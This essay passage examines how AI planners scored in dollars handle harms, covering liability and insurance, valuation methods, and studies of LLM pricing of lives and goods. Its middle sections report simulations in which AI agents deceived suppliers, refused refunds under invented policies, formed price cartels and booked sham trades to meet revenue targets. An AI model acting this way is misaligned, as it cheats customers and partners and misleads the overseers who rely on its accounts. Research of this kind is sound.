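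*Punitive damages* are sums that a court adds to compensation to punish the wrongdoer. They can raise F to the $60m that plan B calls for, but this works only on a rich firm, not on one with $8m. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed a way round the cap. A court can't collect after a catastrophe, but it can add punitive damages to the compensation for small accidents that came from the same dangerous practice.

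Suppose the practice that carries the $4bn risk in the table also has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 mishap. If a court adds about $4m to the damages for the mishap, the expected payment rises by $400,000. That covers the expected harm from the catastrophe, and a firm with $8m can pay it. But if the mishap has only a 1% chance, the extra sum has to be $40m, and the firm's $8m again caps what it pays. Judges would also have to be willing to award unusually large punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the $4m here is forty times the compensation. Some catastrophes may also happen without any small accidents first.

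The remaining option is insurance. Suppose the law makes the factory carry $60m of cover. An insurer that knows the factory will choose plan B expects to pay out 10% of $60m, so it charges at least $6m, and B drops to −$3.0m. The factory's own wealth no longer caps the cost it faces. But an insurer that can't tell which plan the factory will choose has to charge the same premium for all of them, which doesn't change their order. B then ranks first again, $1m ahead of A, and the insurance has removed even the weak deterrent of the factory having its own $8m at risk. As Shavell pointed out, compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and may reduce care when they can't.

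A system with a separate scorer can keep a record of every plan it considered and the predicted gain from each, and an insurer could demand to read it. This is an advantage over ordinary managers, who seldom write down the profitable but illegal plans they rejected. The record is useful only if the firm can't run a second copy of the system in private, and it won't include harms that nobody thought to predict. Insurers also usually exclude deliberate harm, and few would sell $4bn of cover to a firm with $8m.

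So the reply works for accidents that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the firm or its insurer to pay for. It doesn't work for Plan C, whose harm is hard to trace, or for the catastrophe, which is too large for either of them to cover.

### Vending machines run for profit

Researchers have begun to test what AI agents do to other people when the agents' instructions mention only money. In these tests, one language model proposes, judges and carries out each action without having to put a dollar figure on each option. The results are therefore evidence about how a language model responds to being told to make a profit, but only indirect evidence about a system with a separate scorer.

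The best-known tests use Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the AI safety company Andon Labs. *Robber bots* (2026), a working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, used it to study 20 commercial models. Each agent began with $500 and a few snacks and ran a vending machine for a simulated year, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. It had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. In some runs it worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The instructions did not tell the agents to break rules or to follow them.

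Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Three of them formed a price cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member accused another of a "declaration of war" for selling below the agreed price.

The agents' treatment of refunds is the closest match to the factory. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning, so thinking about a complaint cost them money, but their accounts left out the customer's loss. In the logs, agents went from considering each request carefully to rejecting most of them, often without review.

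Soltes told the newspaper that the misconduct was deliberate, and asked whether the company that uses the system, the developer of the model, or the manager who chose it should be held responsible. He thinks the manager is the simplest answer, but much of the saving disappears if a person has to check every decision. Not checking may also suit some managers. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who cheated more when they could leave the cheating to an AI. The effect was especially strong when they only had to set a general goal, as an instruction to "maximize profit" does, and didn't have to ask for anything dishonest.

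### Rivals at the same location

In the version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same place and compete for the same customers. In the round of July 24, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. (A higher figure for Opus 5, $11,182, is its average when running alone, as the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows.)

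TechCrunch's account of the July runs, which Reece (2026) quotes, describes a deal on the price of drinks that each agent bought for $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. The price floor threatened customers, but Sol's undercutting hurt only the other members of the cartel and saved customers a cent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds.

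Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded on prices, but all three made money by deceiving suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of saying nothing when a supplier sent the same shipment twice. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok.

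Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier Claude models, and that the company found none of the deception it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also performed worse. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote, and that it was the only model that tried to start price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

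The evidence that honesty reduces profit is mixed. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The outlet was relaying a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

Nearly all of this misconduct transfers money without destroying anything, because a vending machine business has little opportunity to do physical damage such as polluting a river. When an agent wrongly refuses a $2 refund, the customer loses $2 and the agent keeps it. In a real market, the greater harm would be the loss of trust as buyers and suppliers began to check every claim, and that harm wouldn't appear in any firm's accounts. The simulations support the claim that many models will take money from people whose losses aren't counted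 in the score, but they don't test whether a model would do $6m of damage to gain $3m.

### What the agents wrote to one another

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond stories about cartels and counts how often competing agents send misaligned emails. It covers all 2,583 emails between competitors in 20 year-long Arena runs with 13 models. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. The agents' instructions were to run the business profitably. Li and colleagues searched the 52 of 58 archived instruction files that were machine-readable and found no terms related to deception or collusion, either encouraging or forbidding it.

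A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. This method classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 16.6%). Misaligned emails appeared in every run and in 59 of the 79 individual businesses. About 65% of them contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion.

False claims are hard to interpret, because an agent that reports a payment it never made may have lied or may have lost track. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against a ledger, and in 73% of these cases they had read it within the previous simulated day. Yet Li and colleagues found no explicit intention to deceive in any of the 131 false claims for which they could examine the reasoning. For the other kinds of misaligned email, mostly collusion, they found such an intention in 33 of 87 cases.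 They had only summaries of the reasoning, so the true numbers may be higher. Still, Soltes's statement that the misconduct was deliberate fits the price-fixing better than the false claims. Without the false claims, the overall rate falls to 4.4%, although misaligned emails still appear in 17 of the 20 runs.

The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and models from the same company differed more from one another than the company averages did. Misaligned emails were almost uncorrelated with capability, measured by profit when running alone (−0.07 across 12 models). An agent was more likely to send a rival a misaligned email if that rival had recently sent it one (1.65 times the odds) or if its own stock was low (1.58 times the odds).

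Li and colleagues found that falling revenue made no detectable difference, but they could measure revenue trends for only 196 emails. Their estimate is compatible with the odds falling by nearly three quarters or more than doubling, so it can't show whether agents behave worse when they have less to lose.

The headline figure is probably too low. When one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, the classifier caught only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned. The study is also not an independent check on *Robber bots*, because Petersson is an author of both and both draw on the same Arena runs.

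Andon Labs has since launched *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the first round, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few new companies are profitable after 77 hours, so the losses are little evidence of the models' skill, but they are a reminder that making a profit is easier in a simulated year of vending. The rules also banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, so the round can't show how the agents would have treated customers without such rules.

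### A coffee market with a sales target

Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions in *CoffeeBench*, which makes it the most useful simulation for judging the effect of a score. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000. The instructions tell each agent to maximize its net income and explain the rules, but give no advice on strategy. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

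Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as the tested roaster, averaging $15,925, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at $14,369, Claude Opus 5.5 at $5,577, and a simple rule-based program at $3,163. Part of Sonnet's lead came from hard bargaining with farmers, whom it paid about $4 a kilogram for beans, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this advantage as largely a transfer from the farms, not new value. A score based on one firm's income does not distinguish between the two.

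They observed no misconduct in these runs. Their evidence is that no tested model traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message, which rules out collusion between the roasters but not lies to farmers. The tested models included Opus 5.5, which deceived its suppliers on Vending-Bench.

The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. An agent that missed it would lose its role. The researchers wrote in the prompt that profit and costs were irrelevant to the evaluation, and they left the method entirely to the agent. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, which was running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, when consumers would pay at most about $30. Each firm would record $30,000 of revenue without being better off.

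Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused the swap, replying that it had "no real economic substance". Other models often accepted it. Sugiura and colleagues also tried a target of $8,000 in net income, with and without an accounting rule that writes overpriced stock down to its market value at the end. The table shows how many runs out of three included a sham trade.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no write-down | Income target, with write-down |
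|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is based on only three runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The contrast between Sonnet and the other rivals is harder to attribute to chance, as is the effect of the write-down rule, which made the trades unprofitable and almost eliminated them.

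A sham sale mainly harms whoever relies on the accounts, such as the firm's own board, but the trades also affected other firms. In one run, two copies of Astra sold each other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost. Roasting that kilogram would have turned its price into an expense. To keep the coffee on the books, one roaster turned away orders from both retailers, who had no part in the scheme. It told them that roasting would use up the high-cost beans first and make the batch uneconomic.

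Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades, though the agents still pursued the target by lawful means, such as selling below cost. This is encouraging for companies that use such agents, since adding a sentence costs much less than paying a $60m fine. But these simulations can show only so much about dollar scores, because a language model that acts directly can follow a ban on fraud that has no price attached. A separate scorer that estimates only the firm's money would subtract nothing for the ban alone, although it would subtract something for an audit if it expected a penalty.

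## Estimating a price for goods that are not traded

Suppose the factory's owner decides that the score should count everybody's money, not only the firm's. The scorer then needs a dollar figure for the harm of a dirtier river, which has no market price. Economists can infer a figure from what people buy, or ask people what they would pay for a cleaner river. Governments use both methods to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost, so the methods have been tested, and often misused, for decades.

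### Wages, house prices and the risk of death

A house near a smelter usually sells for less than a similar house in clean air, and the difference is roughly what buyers will pay to avoid the smoke. Houses also differ in size, age and local schools, so economists use statistics on thousands of sales to isolate the effect of the air. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone's *Does Air Quality Matter?* (2005) compared US counties that were under federal pressure to clean up their air in the 1970s with counties that were not. House values rose by about 2% to 3.5% for each 10% fall in airborne particles, or $6,000 to $10,500 on a $300,000 house.

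House prices reflect a health risk only if buyers know about it. In *The Effect of Health Risk on Housing Values* (2004), Lucas Davis studied a Nevada county where an unusual number of children developed leukaemia. House prices there fell by about 15% compared with a neighbouring county, but only after people had heard about the cases. Nobody has yet linked plan C's solvent to any illness, so house prices near the factory wouldn't fall, and this method would value the harm at zero.

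Wages can reveal what people will accept for a risk. If roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers on the ground, and run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year, then 10,000 roofers together receive $10m for a risk that will kill one of them on average. That $10m is the *value of a statistical life*. The same sum can come from payments for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would pay $10m between them and avoid one expected death:

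value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10m

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, stresses that this figure is not the value of a human life. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for $10m. According to the report, the evidence usually comes from people's choices of occupation, their purchases of safer cars and bicycle helmets, and carefully structured surveys. The report also cites an international review of 277 such studies from 49 countries.

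A scorer can use this number to price some harms that have no market. For example, the harm from plan C would come to the assumed $8m if a solvent raised the risk of death by 1 in 125,000 for each of 100,000 neighbours, which is 0.8 expected deaths at $10m each.

The calculation only works for small risks. A roofer who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk would hardly take $5m for a 50% chance of death, although the price per unit of risk is the same. Wages can also mislead. Workers may misjudge the danger, and the people who mind danger least are the likeliest to take dangerous jobs, so their pay may understate what the factory's neighbours would want for the same risk. (Richer people also pay more for safety, which raises a moral problem of its own.)

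### Asking people directly

Some losses don't show up in any price. A person in Ohio who will never visit Alaska, buy a house there or take a job there may still care whether oil kills its sea otters. To value that concern in dollars, economists have to ask people about it. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe a programme and its cost to each household, then ask whether respondents would vote for it, or ask for the most they would pay. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues ran such a survey for the state government. They estimated that the median US household would pay a one-time $31 to prevent another such spill, or about $2.8bn for the whole country.

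Exxon paid for research into whether such answers mean anything. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what their household would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, a second 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

The third group would pay only 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds. Economists call this *scope insensitivity*. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that respondents picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how the picture makes them feel, largely ignoring the number of birds. A dollar score based on these answers would count $80 per household for the first 2,000 birds and $8 for the next 198,000, so after the first few thousand deaths, killing the rest would add little to a plan's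 estimated cost.

Defenders of surveys had some good replies. The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, and a respondent who paid attention to them would have seen little difference. The respondents were shoppers filling in a form, not a random sample questioned by trained interviewers. Many later surveys have found that people will pay more for a larger amount of a good, though how much more is still disputed.

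### Paying to keep a river, or being paid to lose it

Economists can also ask for the smallest sum a person would accept to give something up. This tends to be much larger than the most the person would pay for it, though for most goods one would expect the two sums to be close. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave mugs to half the students in a class and let the class trade them. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that the sum people would accept was on average seven times what they would pay. The ratio was about three for ordinary goods and about ten for public and other non-market goods.

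There are good reasons for part of the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. People can't pay more than they own, but they can refuse any offer, and a modest sum won't make up for losing a river that nothing can replace. Part of the gap may also come from how the experiments were run. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found no gap for mugs after giving subjects practice and a clear explanation of how the trading worked.

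The remaining gap between what people would pay to prevent a harm and what they would accept to allow it can decide which plan is chosen. Suppose a discharge would earn the factory $3m. The people downstream would pay at most $1m to prevent it, but they wouldn't accept less than $10m to allow it. The plan is worth +$2m by the first figure and −$7m by the second. Which figure to use depends on whether the factory has a right to pollute the river or the people have a right to a clean one, and more careful measurement can't settle that.

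### Standards for surveys, and a dispute about them

In the early 1990s, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write US rules for assessing damage from oil spills. It asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether surveys were reliable enough to use. The panel reported in 1993 that surveys could be a starting point for a court's assessment of damages only if they met strict conditions.

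The panel recommended that interviewers question a random sample, preferably face to face. They should ask people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, since few people have practice at naming a price for a coastline. The question should concern willingness to pay, which is the lower of the two measures, and designers in doubt should choose the option that gives the smaller value. Interviewers should remind people that the money would come out of other spending and that other, undamaged places exist. They should let people decline to vote, and should ask for the reasons behind each answer. The panel also wanted evidence that the answers change with the size of the good.

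Economists still disagreed about contingent valuation surveys in 2012, two years after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published both sides. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Jerry Hausman argued that people overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. He also argued that there was still a gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up, and that their answers still didn't respond properly to the amount of the good on offer. He considered the usual test for this last problem too easy, because a survey passes if people offer any more money for a larger amount. He preferred an adding-up test, in which what people would pay for one lake, plus what they would pay for a second once they had the first, should equal what they would pay for both together. Hausman concluded that having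 no number was better than using one from such a survey, and that public decisions should rely on experts instead.

Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available* that researchers had by then run thousands of these surveys in more than 130 countries. He reported that most well-designed surveys passed scope tests, and he blamed the failures largely on poor design. He added that leaving a good out of the calculation usually means valuing it at zero.

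Hausman seems right that a weak scope test can't show that the size of an answer is correct. But his alternative requires someone to weigh the damage outside the calculation. Government officials can do that. In a system whose actor simply carries out the highest-scoring plan, damage without a price counts as zero, which makes Carson's point hard to answer.

### A language model as the surveyor

A good survey takes months and a lot of money, while the factory's planner may produce a new list of plans every hour. A language model could instead estimate what people would pay, but nobody knows the right answer to check its estimates against.

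Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, proposed judging models by the methods economists already use on people. Economists can check, without knowing what a clean river is worth, whether households are less likely to vote for one as the tax rises, whether they will pay at least as much for a large improvement as for a smaller one it includes, and whether richer households will pay more.

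Alexander and Kling used a published survey about water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. Its nine scenarios combine three kinds of improvement with three places: the household's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, and the whole region, which is roughly 25 times as large and includes the household's home. They put each scenario to six models at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They asked every question ten times, which produced 16,200 votes, two of which their program could not read. They told the model that it was advising a family of four, and let it reason before voting yes or no. If a person would pay less for a strictly larger improvement, that may reflect odd preferences, but it is a mistake for an adviser to recommend this to a family.

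Two older models failed the simplest test. For a family earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its answers about single watersheds, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was somewhere else, but voted yes at nearly any price when it was the family's own. In five of eight comparisons, these two models also placed a lower value on the whole region than on the single watershed inside it.

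The two newest of the six, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. At $3,000, the share of yes votes fell to 0% for Sonnet 5 and 8% for Terra. But Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's about six times. The table gives the estimates for one of the three improvements, in dollars a year, at an income of $75,000.

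| | Own watershed | Another watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original survey | 316 | 165 | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |

Alexander and Kling conclude that passing their tests shows a model's answers to be coherent, not correct. A model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, and its training on the economics literature may have taught it which answers pass. The human averages aren't the correct answers either. People would pay about the same for their own watershed as for a region 25 times its size, an insensitivity to scale much like that in the bird study.

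The table also supports Hausman's complaint about easy tests. Sonnet 5 passes because $1,463 is more than $1,155, but the extra $308 covers about two dozen more watersheds, and Sonnet 5 valued a single such watershed at $462. This doesn't prove an error, since a family may well care less about clean rivers after the first, but a model can evidently pass a scope test even when its valuations rise very little with quantity.

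How the question was asked also changed the answers. In an earlier round with the four older models, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes at $3,000 every time for a poorer family. Its answers were 2.8 times as large when it was allowed to reason before naming a figure. The researchers had not yet swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the ballot question, so some of the support for taxes may reflect a tendency to answer yes.

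Overpricing a harm can do damage. Suppose a plan earns $3.0m and does $0.5m of harm to the river. If the harm is priced correctly, the plan scores $2.5m and beats plan C, which scores $2.3m. If a model prices the harm at $2.0m, four times its true size, the plan scores $1.0m, and the actor chooses plan C, whose harm nobody has priced.

### Good at order, poor at size

Other work suggests that models are better at ranking outcomes than at judging how far apart those outcomes are. For *UtilityBench* (2026), a test in which some errors are more serious than others, 25 people and a set of language models judged how serious the consequences would be in 1,500 cases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed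 in risk and return. The models reliably rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and they rarely contradicted their own rankings. But adding a third option that was plainly worse than the other two often changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other.

A dollar score subtracts harm from profit, so it requires the size of each harm and not just a ranking of harms. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates of willingness to pay are consistent with each other in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that somebody would pay $50 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single scale of value could faithfully reproduce the models' judgments. A scorer built on such estimates could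 rank the same plans differently depending on which questions were used to get the estimates.

The wording of a description can also change the estimated price. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 choices between hotel rooms and calculated the price those choices implied for each feature. Guests in an earlier Hong Kong study would pay HK$437 a night for access to the hotel club and HK$771 for a harbour view. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied HK$1,874 for the club and only HK$511 for the view, while GPT-4o's implied HK$1,349 and HK$116. The prompt described the club at some length, including its breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut that description, Llama's figure for the club fell to HK$864.

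Information about the guest had much larger effects. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was told that an employer was paying and wanted the guest to be comfortable, its choices implied a value of HK$92,562 a night for the club, though no room in the hotel cost more than HK$3,200. When it was told that the guest was a student on a tight budget, it chose the cheapest room every time. Using information about the customer is part of the job, and both shifts were in a sensible direction, but they were unreasonably large.

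A model's general attitude to the environment is a poor guide to the prices it gives. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a long-running German survey to 31 models. Nineteen came out greener than the average German in both their beliefs and their expressions of concern. Yet when asked about the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, most models gave between €50 and €200, below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300. Sonnet 5 and Terra, by contrast, had gone far above the human averages for clean water, so one can't correct the models' prices by dividing them all by a constant.

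The same model's price for preserving ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for an answer in billions or trillions. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the answers to their price questions, because the models may not have understood them. A scorer would use the answers without accounting for that uncertainty.

### Exchange rates between lives

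Models can also price lives without anybody asking them to. In 2025, researchers had models choose many times between outcomes such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a different number in another. For each country they fitted a curve to the choices,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of people saved, U measures how strongly the model prefers that outcome, and a and b are constants for that country. The exchange rate between two countries follows from the numbers of people at which their curves give the same U. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life. If asked outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

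The shape of the curve is also troubling, because it means that going from 10 lives saved to 100 is worth the same as going from 100 to 1,000, which is a mild form of what happened with the birds. The researchers reported that the curve often fitted the models' choices very well.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenged the finding about countries. In its experiment, GPT-4o compared lives in different countries on two scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. The model consistently valued all lives equally when it could choose the midpoint, and its answers produced a ranking of countries only when it could not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found something similar across 24 models. When they could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

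Forced comparisons still produce rankings of countries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that saving 60 people in Kenya, Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of Congo ranks near the top by fitted value. But in blind comparisons of 8,400 pairs of work samples, it finds no sign that models did better work for the outcomes they ranked higher.

The critics have probably shown that GPT-4o has no settled view that an American life is worth a tenth of a Japanese life. This is less reassuring for dollar scores, because a scorer that must return one number for every plan cannot give a neutral answer. The simplest protection is to have people choose one value of a statistical life and write it into the program, so that the model only has to estimate how many deaths a plan would cause.

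### A harm that left the dollar column

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did much of what a careful dollar scorer would have to do. It estimated how many deaths and illnesses a new rule on air pollution would prevent, put a dollar value on them, and compared the total with the cost to industry. Most of the benefit came from reducing two pollutants, ozone and the fine particles known as PM2.5, which are small enough to pass deep into the lungs. When the agency tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it said the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent.

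The practice ended on January 12, 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The change appeared in the economic analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, where the EPA (2026) argues that its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision. It objects especially to the shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by a national average for harm per ton, because a ton released upwind of a city hurts more people than a ton released in a desert. It also considers the health effects less certain where the air already meets national standards, as it does in more and more places. The agency says it will keep counting tons of emissions and will put a price on the harm again when it is confident enough in its models, but it gives no date for doing so.

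The same document links fine particles to premature death, heart disease and asthma attacks, and lists children among those most at risk. It describes these harms in words but still gives the costs in dollars, as a net saving of between $33.8m and $87.0m at a 3% discount rate. The saving depends on how many large, efficient turbines companies build under a loosened limit. If they build two every five years, the rule saves $33.8m, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, fall by a total of 765 tons by 2032. If they build four, emissions rise by 220 tons, yet the rule looks better in dollars because it saves $87.0m.

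Pricing the pollution might reverse that. By the document's figures, one of these turbines saves its owner about $26m over 30 years compared with a less efficient model, but emits about 118 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If both continue for the turbine's whole life and are discounted at 3%, the saving outweighs the pollution only if each extra ton does less than about $11,000 of harm. The agency has stopped estimating the harm per ton, which would settle the question.

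Resources for the Future replies that the EPA had published ranges and tested alternative assumptions for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved its methods. The national standards are policy decisions and don't mark a level below which air is harmless. Most experts the agency consulted saw no safe threshold for fine particles. The critics also point out that the agency still adds up costs, which are uncertain too, and includes only a few lines on how wrong they might be.

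The agency has a fair point about national averages, and a single figure for a benefit can look more exact than it is. But the usual remedy for an uncertain number is to give a wide range. If a ton of pollution might do $2,000 to $50,000 of harm, publishing that range would be more informative than publishing no figure. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the 2024 analysis of a stricter version of the turbine rule put the health benefits at up to $670m.

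An agency spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing a health effect is different from not considering it. That can be true, since an official who reads the pages on asthma may reject a rule even though it saves money. The law doesn't clearly forbid the change either. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell, who once ran the EPA's air office, says the agency must consider both costs and benefits but courts haven't told it how (Bracewell, 2026).

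The new policy extends beyond turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports an agency email saying that the same language will apply to every proposal from the air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. The Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups have petitioned the agency to reconsider the turbine rule. In September 2026, the agency went ahead with most of the power-plant repeal, and an EPA fact sheet (2026) puts the savings at up to $310bn.

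In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the health benefits lost through the power-plant repeal alone are worth more than twice the savings the EPA claims. It projects that the extra pollution from that repeal and from finished and planned changes to car rules will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. The estimate relies on forecasts of electricity demand, car sales and other factors decades ahead, so the true number could be much higher or lower, but the number of deaths won't depend on whether the EPA puts a price on them.

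## Objections to pricing some harms at all

A better survey can correct a price that is too high or too low, but only if there is a right price to find. Some philosophers argue that some harms have no right price. Others object to using a price even where one exists, and many economists worry that the price depends too much on how rich the victim is.

### Values with no exchange rate

The argument from *incommensurability* concerns the rate at which a scorer converts harm into dollars:

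1. A dollar score can be relied on to rank plans only if every harm has an exchange rate with money.
2. Some harms have no such rate, because no common unit measures both them and money.
3. So a dollar score can't be relied on to rank plans that involve those harms.

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that things can be ranked without a common unit. A person may be sure that a friend's death is worse than a ruined holiday without being able to say how many times worse. But scoring harms in dollars requires knowing how much worse one is than another, as well as which is worse.

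The usual support for the second premise is the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz imagined somebody choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, yet a small pay rise doesn't seem to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of the argument, which also applies to a case closer to the factory.

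Suppose the factory offers a town $3m for a riverside meadow where people have held a midsummer fair for centuries. After careful thought, the townspeople judge the money neither better nor worse than the meadow. If the two were equally good, adding $1,000 to the offer would make the money better than the meadow, but it doesn't. So the $3m is neither better than the meadow, worse than it, nor equal to it. A dollar score can't represent this, because any value it gives the meadow must be more than, less than or equal to $3m.

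Some philosophers reply that one option is better and the townspeople just can't tell which. John Broome argues instead that "at least as good as" is vague, like "bald". A man with few hairs may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting the hairs won't help. Chang accepts the argument but thinks the options can still be compared in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and no single small step up the series could make him incomparable with the next. So he must be comparable with Michelangelo too, even though neither is more creative and they are not equals.

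If the townspeople don't know the meadow's value, the scorer can average over the possible values, as it would for any uncertain number. Under vagueness or parity, a range of values is acceptable and no fact singles out one of them. The economist Jonathan Aldred examined rough equality, a relative of parity, and concluded that it is too weak a form of comparison to support cost-benefit analysis. His later article *Incommensurability and Monetary Valuation* (2006) observed that this philosophical literature had so far done little to change how economists work.

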